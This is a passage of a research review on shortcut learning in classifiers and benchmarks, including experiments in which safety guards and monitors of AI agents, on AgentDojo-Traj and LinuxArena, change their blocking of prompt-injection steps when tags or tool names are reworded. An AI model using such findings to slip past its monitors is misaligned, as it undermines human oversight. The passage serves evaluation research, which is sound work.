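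The gains and losses can also cancel out. *AgentForesight* (2026) introduced AFTraj, in which a judge reads a log as it grows and raises an alarm at the first faulty turn. Xu and Gao tested judges on its 163 official test failures, of which 108 were injected and 55 happened naturally. A classifier that read only the current turn found 82 of them, and so did GPT-4.1, but only 36 were the same failures. The results differ greatly by source:

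| Method | Natural | Injected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-8B's activations | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| One-turn classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |

The probe is in first place only because two-thirds of the failures are injected. If *w* is the weight on injected failures, its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in percentage points is

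13.89*w* − 23.64(1 − *w*)

DeepSeek V4 Pro would tie with the top-ranked model at *w* = 63.0%, close to the test's actual share of 66.3%. With equal weights, it would lead by 4.9 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to find the mistakes that agents make on their own, although the benchmark ranks it second.

The one-turn classifier's advantage on injected errors may not come entirely from the injections, because all the coding failures in the test were injected, while most failures in agentic tasks were natural. Among the 68 agentic failures, the advantage shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the confidence interval included zero.

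*AgentForesight* reports that a model trained on AFTraj also beat GPT-4.1 by 19.59 points on a separate benchmark, Who&When, and concludes that the model did not merely learn AFTraj's artifacts. This is good evidence that the model learned something general, but it does not show how much of its AFTraj score came from those artifacts.

The third benchmark, *Aegis* (2025), introduced errors into successful conversations between several AI agents and kept the conversations that then failed as intended. A judge has to name all the faulty agents. The benchmark's usual metric, micro-F1, pools the names from all the conversations before calculating F1. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on this metric, and a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule. GPT-4.1 was clearly doing something the rule wasn't.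 The micro-F1 scores didn't show this because the rule got credit for the faulty agents it named, even though it also named the innocent ones.

### Paired edits for safety guards

Agent-safety guards raise the same problem, since tool names and other cues predict the labels in AgentDojo-Traj. Demirkiran and Ernstberger, in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, separate three levels of evidence:

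1. Label predictability: a limited rule can predict the labels from the cue.
2. Association: the guard blocks more often when the cue is present. Among comparable steps, the difference is Δ = Pr(block | cue) − Pr(block | no cue).
3. Paired decision sensitivity: the guard's decisions change when someone edits the cue. For an edit *T*, the effect is the average over all steps *x* of Pr(block *T*(*x*)) − Pr(block *x*).

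A monitor can agree with a shortcut feature because it detects the intended signal, so an association between them is only a reason to run an experiment. For example, in LinuxArena, which contains records of agents working on live software, attacks use shorter commands on average, and command length alone predicts the label with an AUC of about 0.91. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 also distinguished attacks from honest work, so it might have been responding to length. But among records with commands of roughly similar length, the monitor's AUC was still 0.896, while the AUC for length fell to 0.607.

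In AgentDojo-Traj, the suspected shortcut was a pair of "information" tags around the text an attacker has planted. The tags also appear in the records of many safe steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with tags and 0.4% of those without. For the six other guards, the gap was between 3.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But tagged and untagged steps also differ in what the user asked for and what the agent had done, so the tags might not have caused the gap.

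Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore chose 64 tagged steps, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of four domains, and made four edited versions of each. In the first, they relabelled the tags "untrusted external content". In the second, they replaced the tool names with meaningless codes, and in the third they did both. The fourth was a placebo in which they changed only the line breaks and spacing of the data.

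Haiku can give different answers to the same input, so they ran each version three times and mixed the calls together. If Haiku blocks the original in all three calls and the edited version in one, that step contributes −67 points to the average. These are the averages over all 64 steps:

| Edit | Change in blocking, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tags relabelled | −8.3 | −15.1 to −2.5 |
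| Tool names replaced | +11.5 | +2.7 to +20.6 |
| Both | −2.6 | −9.0 to +3.0 |
| Spacing only | −1.6 | −6.8 to +2.8 |

With the placebo's effect subtracted, the first two changes are −6.8 and +13.0 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. Its measured accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.8% with the new tags and fell to 62.0% with the new tool names. Rewording a step without changing the action being judged can therefore change a guard's score considerably.

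The result did not carry over to other guards. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same two edits changed the blocking rate by 0.0 and +1.0 points, although Luna had also blocked tagged safe steps more often (by 10.5 points). A compressed copy of TS-Guard, which always gives the same answer to the same input, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tags changed. Repeated calls matter for Luna because, when single calls were compared, its decision differed between the original and an edited version on 6% to 7% of steps, but it differed about as often between two calls with identical input.

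### Swapping the evidence

An experiment can also test whether a model depends on the intended signal. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, gives each question or claim the evidence from a different item and measures how much accuracy falls:

ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with swapped evidence

A ΔEvi near zero means that the model does about as well with the wrong evidence as with the right evidence. Shao compares ΔEvi with a conventional audit score, the accuracy of a classifier that sees only metadata (such as the type of question) divided by the full model's accuracy. In an artificial dataset built to show that the two can disagree, the audit score was 0.643, which made the metadata look only moderately predictive, but ΔEvi was zero.

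A weak model can make a good benchmark look bad in this test. On SNLI, ΔEvi was −0.010 for a simple logistic regression, meaning it was slightly more accurate with the wrong premises, so the premise seemed not to matter. But ΔEvi was between 0.26 and 0.37 for four neural networks, including BERT, so the regression had just failed to learn the relation between the sentences. Uneven labels can also produce a ΔEvi near zero. On Shao's version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, ΔEvi stayed near zero for three neural networks, but 578 of the 600 test items had the same label.

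The models may also know the answers already. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and six language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge rather than a cue in the wording.

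A large drop doesn't prove that a model reasons well either. On FEVER, where a model checks claims against evidence, swapping the evidence lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 0.68. One model responded by declining to judge nearly every claim, which is correct when the evidence is about something else, but a model could do that by noticing that the claim and the evidence share few words. The models that failed on HANS would probably also show a large drop, because their rule depends on the premise.

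### When an edit changes more than the cue

A paired edit is a fair test of shortcut reliance only if it leaves the correct answer and the relevant evidence unchanged. Both edits that affected Haiku may fail this condition. The new tags mark the text more clearly as coming from an untrusted source, which is relevant to safety. The meaningless tool names might make a cautious guard more likely to flag a step, even though the tools' descriptions were still there. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have independent reviewers check that the edited steps were equivalent, and they claim only that Haiku is sensitive to these particular edits.

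Even edits that preserve meaning can change a model's score. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) rewrote MMLU questions with synonyms. GPT-5 Nano's score, 69.6% on the original questions, changed by 10.2 points, and Mistral Large's, originally 80.0%, changed by 9.4. Changing only the grammar, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, changed scores by about two points. So if accuracy falls by nine points after a researcher rewords a suspected cue, the drop may have nothing to do with the cue.

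The remedy is a control edit that changes the text to a similar degree but leaves the cue intact. A change in spacing is a weak control for a change in wording, since it adds and removes no words. Xu and Gao used a closer control to test whether judges relied on the wording of ALFAgent's faulty steps. They had a language model paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step and, as a control, at the step before it. People who compared 60 of the paraphrases with the originals found 56 equivalent in meaning and four slightly different. Neither edit had a detectable effect on the accuracy of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

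An edit can also change too little to remove the cue. After the faulty steps were paraphrased, the one-step classifier, without retraining, still found 273 of the 285 errors in this experiment, so most of the cue remained. The judges' steady accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that they ignore the wording.

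## Why do neural networks learn shortcuts, and can training prevent it?

In the star-and-moon pictures, location predicted the training labels as well as shape did, so training did not favour shape. It is harder to explain why BERT learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, because some of its training examples contradicted that rule. A small calculation shows how training can favour a cue that is sometimes wrong over one that is always right.

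### The first step of training

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed a more general version of this example in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Each input has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two features. The core feature always equals the label. The shortcut feature is three times as large in magnitude, but its sign matches the label's in only 95% of cases. The other 5% are conflict examples.

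Let *w*꜀ and *w*ₛ be the weights that a logistic regression gives the core and shortcut features. Multiplying its weighted sum by the label *y* (+1 or −1) gives the margin, *m*, which is positive when the answer is right. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of log(1 + e^(−*m*)), by gradient descent, repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each example pushes the weights towards its correct answer with a strength of 1/(1 + e^*m*), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label.

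With all weights at zero, every example pushes with a strength of 0.5. The average pushes are:

- core weight: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- shortcut weight: 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

The first step therefore sets the weights in the ratio 1 to 2.7. The margin of a conflict example is 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, so the classifier gets all of these wrong. With a step size of 1, training continues like this:

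| Steps | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin when the features agree | Margin when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.03 | 0.49 | 7.50 | 4.55 |

After the first step, each ordinary example pushes on the weights with a strength of only 0.01, while each conflict example pushes with a strength of 0.97. The shortcut weight starts to fall, and after 23 steps the classifier classifies every example correctly.

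The model still uses the shortcut after a million training steps. Gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights. Here that classifier puts no weight on the shortcut, because any such weight would lower the margin of one group. But gradient descent approaches it very slowly, because the core weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps while the shortcut weight settles near 0.49. The shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature falls from about 24% after 1,000 steps to 11% after a million. At 1,000 steps, a conflicting shortcut a little over four times its usual size would flip the answer.

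Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers generally show this slow decline on similarly easy tasks, and that the decline is slower when the shortcut predicts the label better. They call the cause a statistical skew. To look for it in neural networks, they made two versions of every image in a dataset, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that didn't. They then duplicated the matching versions until there were ten for every non-matching one. Networks trained on this larger set relied more on the shortcut, even though the duplicates added no new images.

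### When the best margin uses the shortcut

More training would eventually solve the problem in the two-feature example, but it may not with real images because of what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. They found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of images by the intended features alone, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual images. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and the intended features only for the few conflict examples. The maximum-margin solution keeps the weights small, so it uses the shortcut too.

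A classifier can also memorise the conflict examples, where the shortcut disagrees with the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* by adding 298 features of pure noise to a problem with two features, a shortcut and a core feature. The shortcut was ten times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't. It had used the noise to fit the conflict examples in the training set, which didn't help it classify new ones.

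Many researchers had blamed shortcut learning partly on models having more weights than training examples. But Puli and colleagues studied a classifier with only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, and they proved that the maximum-margin solution itself can depend more on the shortcut than on a core feature that predicts the label perfectly.

Their remedy, margin control, changes the loss so that it rises again once a margin passes a threshold. This pushes all margins towards the same value. In the two-feature example, the margins are *w*꜀ + 3*w*ₛ and *w*꜀ − 3*w*ₛ, which are equal only if the shortcut weight is zero.

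The correlation behind a skew can be hidden. In another of Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, most pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. A network's accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test picture was greenish. The researchers traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

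### Simple features crowd out complex ones

So far, both features have been equally simple, because a single straight boundary can separate the classes using either one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied features that differ in simplicity in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The classes might lie on opposite sides of one boundary for a simple feature, and alternate in five or seven bands for a complex one.

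When simple and complex features each predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simple ones, even when there was one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Shah and colleagues checked this by shuffling features among the examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones.

They found the same with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

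The preference for simple features can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. In one experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time, and each of the complex seven-band features was always right. Networks scored about 95% because they used only the simple feature. Networks of the same size trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

This is stronger than the slow correction in the two-feature example, because the networks learned nothing from the better features. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where it is easier to define what a feature is.

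### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for why a network may never learn the second feature. Once the network classifies an example confidently by one feature, that example barely pushes the weights. In the two-feature calculation, the push from an ordinary example fell from 0.5 to 0.01 after one step. Ordinary examples also contain the core feature, but after that step they do little to help the network learn it.

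The formal definition compares networks at the end of training. If *sᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* in the training data and *zⱼ*\* is the trained network's response to feature *j*, then feature *i* starves feature *j* when

d*zⱼ*\* / d(*sᵢ*²) < 0

In other words, making one feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the other.

Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy for shortcut learning, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output. This penalizes very confident answers, which favors networks that spread their confidence over several features. Margin control works similarly.

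Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, and one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned to use colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. It did better on the full images because it had also learned the shapes and made less confident predictions from colour.

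The 68.4% is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to choose the settings for all the methods. They also note that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the strongest one remains reliable.

### Predictive and available features

A network can also rely on a feature because it is easy to extract from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this property availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label. For example, a large patch of background is more available than a small bird.

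Some use of a shortcut may be statistically justified when the core feature is imperfect, so they measured the excess:

shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the best possible classifier's reliance on it

In their artificial data, the core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right less often but could be up to 64 times as large. Networks with nonlinear layers relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were relatively unbiased, unlike in the earlier calculations, because here neither feature was perfect and there was no added noise to memorise. Under these conditions, a linear model's weights have a best finite value that training can reach, and making a feature larger only makes its weight smaller.

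For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derived how a feature's size trades off against its reliability. If *a* is the feature's size and *μ* is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger *a* × *μ*. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The derivation depends on several approximations, so the exact threshold matters less than the principle that a network can favor a less reliable feature if it is large enough.

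The principle also held for images. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a network relied more on the circle when it was larger, even if the square's colour was a better guide to the label. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network more accurate on birds in the wrong habitat.

### How reliable a cue is early in training

If the first steps matter so much, it might help to make the shortcut unreliable at the beginning. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by laying one of ten textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. They varied how often the texture matched the object during early training, and then trained the networks further on images where it always matched. These are the results on conflict examples, averaged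 over two types of network:

| How often the texture matched at first | Correct before further training | After one pass through the new data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The early training helped, but one pass through the new data removed most of the benefit. This was a harsh test because the new data contained no conflict examples, which would have rewarded continued use of the object. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not help if the texture still matched every time.

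### Waterbirds and the worst-off group

Researchers often compare remedies on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto other backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

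Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the large groups dominate. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

1. Give every group *g* the same weight, *q*.
2. Take a training example and calculate its loss.
3. Multiply its group's weight by e^(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
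4. Update the network, with the size of the step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. In the two-feature example, this makes the initial gradient for the shortcut's weight 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3) = 0, so the classifier starts by learning only the core feature.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, on celebrity photographs from CelebA, where hair colour is linked to gender, and on MultiNLI, where negation words are linked to contradiction. These are the worst-group accuracies:

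| Dataset | Ordinary training | Groups sampled equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The ordinary network's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0%, which hid its failures on the smallest groups. Group DRO lowered the average to 93.5%.

These results depended on stopping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero, so group DRO has nothing to improve. With standard settings on CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large weights. On Waterbirds, the penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0%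 to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the rare images and fitted the common ones instead. With group DRO, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%.

### Learning from early mistakes

Group DRO needs to know the background in every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found a cheaper way to locate the conflict examples:

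1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each of those examples repeated several times.

The two-feature example shows why the first network must stop training early. After one step, it misclassifies exactly the conflict examples, and including each of them 19 times would balance the two groups. After 23 steps, it classifies every example correctly, so its mistakes can no longer be used to find the conflict examples.

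Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Liu and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training and closed 75% of the gap to group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats by measuring worst-group accuracy on a small set with group labels, and they found that these labels were essential.

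A network's mistakes identify conflict examples only approximately. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied ways to choose small training sets from ten datasets with known shortcuts. In one comparison, a trained network's errors and uncertainty identified conflict examples better than chance on all five datasets tested. Selecting the difficult examples often weakened the correlation between shortcut and label, but training on them did not reliably produce a network that did well on every group.

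### Retraining only the last layer

An image network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers extract, giving each a weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary training on images where bird type correlates with background produces features of both the bird and the background. Reducing the network's reliance on the background may therefore require changing only the last layer's weights. The researchers trained the network as usual, froze every layer except the last, and fitted a new last layer on a much smaller dataset with equal numbers of images for each combination of bird type and background.

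This finding is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of simplicity bias, because a new last layer could not recover the bird if the network had ignored it completely. The difference may arise because Waterbirds networks usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they already have features useful for recognizing birds. A network trained from scratch on artificial data starts without any learned features.

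The intended signal can also be present in an early layer and missing from the last. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Discounting what a biased model already knows

An audit classifier can also help reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts, through a method called a product of experts. For language inference, a researcher first trains a classifier on the hypothesis alone and freezes it. The researcher then trains the main model on the premise and the hypothesis, multiplying its probability for each label by the frozen classifier's probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. After training, the researcher uses the main model alone.

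Suppose that a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the biased classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model is undecided, the combined prediction is the same as the biased classifier's:

| Correct label | Push on the main model alone | Push with the biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.95 |

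Training pushes up the correct label's score in proportion to one minus that label's probability. The main model therefore learns little from examples where the cue is right and much more from those where it is wrong. This uses gradient starvation deliberately, since the biased classifier already captures the shortcut and leaves the main model little gradient for learning it. The method can also keep the main model from learning useful evidence, because it discounts everything the biased classifier has learned, whether or not it is a shortcut.

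### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of these remedies require someone to identify the shortcut first:

| Remedy | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example |
| Repeating early mistakes | Group labels for a smaller set, to choose the settings |
| Retraining the last layer | A small dataset with equal groups |
| Product of experts | A classifier that uses the shortcut and little else |
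| Spectral decoupling, margin control | No group labels for training, but some way to choose the settings |

Balancing birds across backgrounds does not remove other shortcuts, such as a photographer's signature that appears equally often with both backgrounds. Removing one shortcut can even increase reliance on another. Suppose the two-feature example had a second shortcut, identical to the first in every input. Gradient descent would give each shortcut a weight near 0.25. If the researcher then prevented the classifier from using the first shortcut, the second's weight would settle near 0.49. A test of only the first shortcut would show that the classifier no longer used it, but would miss the increased reliance on the second.

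Puli and colleagues compared training methods without using shortcut labels, even to choose the settings. In these tests, margin control always did better than ordinary training and the two-stage methods, such as repeating examples misclassified early in training. It assumes the intended signal can predict every label, which is reasonable for recognising birds but less so for diagnosing a disease from an X-ray. Remedies can also fail when the shortcut is hard to separate from the intended signal, as Fomin found with malicious prompts.

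### Scale and pretraining

A larger model that has already learned from a huge amount of data might depend less on the quirks of one dataset. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this in text classifiers. They planted seven kinds of shortcut in reviews and online comments, from single words to an author's style. In one dataset, they added "honestly" to every comment that expressed excitement, to none of the neutral ones, and to some of those in between. BERT classified 91.4% of new comments correctly when the pattern held and 20.3% when they reversed it.

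Zhou and colleagues also trained three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were not consistently more robust than the smaller ones, and methods designed to resist shortcuts sometimes did better than any of them. No model or method resisted all seven kinds of shortcut.

Those models are now old, but more recent experiments also suggest that pretraining gives a model limited protection against later training on biased data. In Xu and Gao's work, for example, judges fine-tuned on a flawed benchmark relied on the flaw far more than GPT-4.1 did.

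Park and colleagues found something similar with images. They took seven fixed ways of representing a picture, most of them from pretrained networks, including the widely used DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They then trained only a simple classifier on top, using the photographs with textures:

| How often the texture matched in training | Correct on conflict examples | Chose the texture's label |
|---|---|---|
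| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The representations contained enough information to recognise many of the objects, but the classifier used little of it when the texture always matched the label in training. When the texture did not match the label in a quarter of the training images, accuracy on conflict examples stayed much closer to its level without the shortcut. Pretraining can give a model the features it needs, but the later training data must still include examples where using them reduces the training error.

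## When is a predictive cue fair evidence?

Anyone who wants to remove shortcuts first has to decide which cues are shortcuts. Some cases are easy. The point where the agent's reasoning stops in the ALFAgent logs that Xu and Gao studied is a side effect of how the benchmark's makers injected the errors, and it is no evidence of a mistake. Three other cues are harder to judge:

- Negation in TruthfulQA. It is more common in true answers, but a denial is often the right reply to a question about a misconception.
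- The "information" tags around attackers' text in AgentDojo-Traj. They predict which steps are unsafe, but a careful guard would want to know that the text came from outside.
- The usual height of a refrigerator. If a question asks how tall the refrigerator in a picture is, a model can come close without looking, because most are about 150 to 180 cm tall.

### A test for single features

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the strictest rule. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. If the labels are 0 and 1, and *x*ᵢ is a feature such as the presence of a word, then p(*y* = 1 | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every *i*. Under this rule, any single feature that predicts the label is an artifact, whatever the feature means.

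They argue that understanding language is a task of this kind. The word "amazing" usually indicates a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate labels should use the word as a cue. In a test of understanding, though, they want no single word to give information about the label by itself, so that a solver has to work out how the words combine.

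Their test for artifacts compares two proportions. If a feature occurs *n* times, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected from an uninformative feature, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Namjoo and colleagues counted the word "no" in 195 true answers and 49 false ones in TruthfulQA, so *n* = 244 and *p̂* = 0.80. Half of all the answers are true, so *p*₀ = 0.5 and *z* = 9.3. When Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, their Bonferroni correction put the threshold at about 5, so "no" would count as an artifact even by that standard.

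The choice of baseline *p*₀ can change whether a cue looks predictive. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* reports that the tags appear in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones, so 52% of tagged steps are unsafe. If *p*₀ is 50%, *z* is only 1.2. If *p*₀ is 29%, the share of all steps that are unsafe, *z* is about 13. The second baseline is the right one when labels are unbalanced, although 13 is too high because steps from the same interaction are not independent.

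### Why ordinary annotation fails the test

Gardner and colleagues also explain why nearly every dataset will contain artifacts by this definition. Suppose that a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example combines a certain word with the label 0, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. Before any rejections, the word goes with each label half of the time. Afterwards, the two labels are in the ratio 1 to (1 − *r*), so

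p(*y* = 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.1, 52.6% of examples containing the word have label 1. With *r* = 0.75, the share is 80%, the same as for "no" in TruthfulQA. Gardner and colleagues use the model to represent anything with a similar effect, such as the sample sentences in a task's instructions, and don't claim that annotators work this way.

A larger dataset makes this bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. With two balanced labels and a threshold of *z* = 5, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if 75% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 52.5% is enough. Hiring more annotators reduces the bias unless they all share the same habit.

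In SNLI, the test flags far more words than the 2018 audits did. The words with the strongest evidence for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are only slightly more common under that label but occur very often. Models seem to learn even these weak associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. On average, its probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

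A high *z* shows that a feature is informative, but not that using it would be a mistake. Gardner and colleagues tested a task in which a program decides whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase nearly always belongs to the noun. They don't call this an artifact, because English grammar hardly allows anything else. They needed their knowledge of English to make this exception, since the statistic alone would have flagged the pair.

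### Would changing the feature change the answer?

Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that whether a feature predicts the label is a separate question from whether changing the feature would change the correct label. He uses an artificial set of restaurant reviews, each made of a dish, a verb and an adjective, to show that the two answers can differ.

Suppose reviewers love pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review. But "the pizza was delicious" stays positive if you replace "pizza" with "sushi", so the label doesn't depend on the dish.

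Suppose that exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb, as in "isn't bad" or "isn't good". Each verb and each adjective then occurs equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label, even though changing either the verb or the adjective reverses it.

Real writers don't negate half of their sentences. If they use negation in 10% of reviews, whatever the label, "good" appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. The word is then an artifact by Gardner and colleagues' rule, although nobody introduced any bias. Eisenstein concludes that datasets in which every feature satisfies this rule will be "vanishingly rare". He recommends concentrating on features like "pizza", which predict the label although the label doesn't depend on them. Word counts alone can't identify these features, because someone has to know that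 a dish's name doesn't affect the sentiment.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had turned the same idea into a requirement for models. If *Z* is something that shouldn't matter, and *X*(*z*) is the text as it would have been with *Z* set to *z*, a model *f* is counterfactually invariant when

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

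Researchers can't observe the same review written about a different genre of film, so they need conditions they can check in ordinary data to test whether a model is invariant, meaning that its predictions wouldn't change if only the genre did. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, so here the label causes the text, and an invariant model's predictions should have the same distribution in every genre among films with the same rating. The distributions can still differ between genres when all ratings are combined. If 80% of the romantic comedies and 40% of the horror films in a dataset have good ratings, a perfect model will predict "good" twice as often for the comedies, and forcing the two rates to be equal would make it less accurate. When the text causes the label instead, and some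 third factor links the label to the cue, the predictions should have the same overall distribution whatever the value of the cue. A model that fails the relevant condition isn't invariant, but meeting the condition doesn't prove that a model is.

Even with the causal definition, researchers must decide which links are spurious for their purpose. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, a model predicts how many people will mark a product review as helpful, and positive reviews get more votes. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more helpful reviews. Or book reviewers may be more cheerful, and book buyers quicker to click "helpful". Veitch and colleagues treat only the second link as non-causal, but they leave that decision open for both.

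### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

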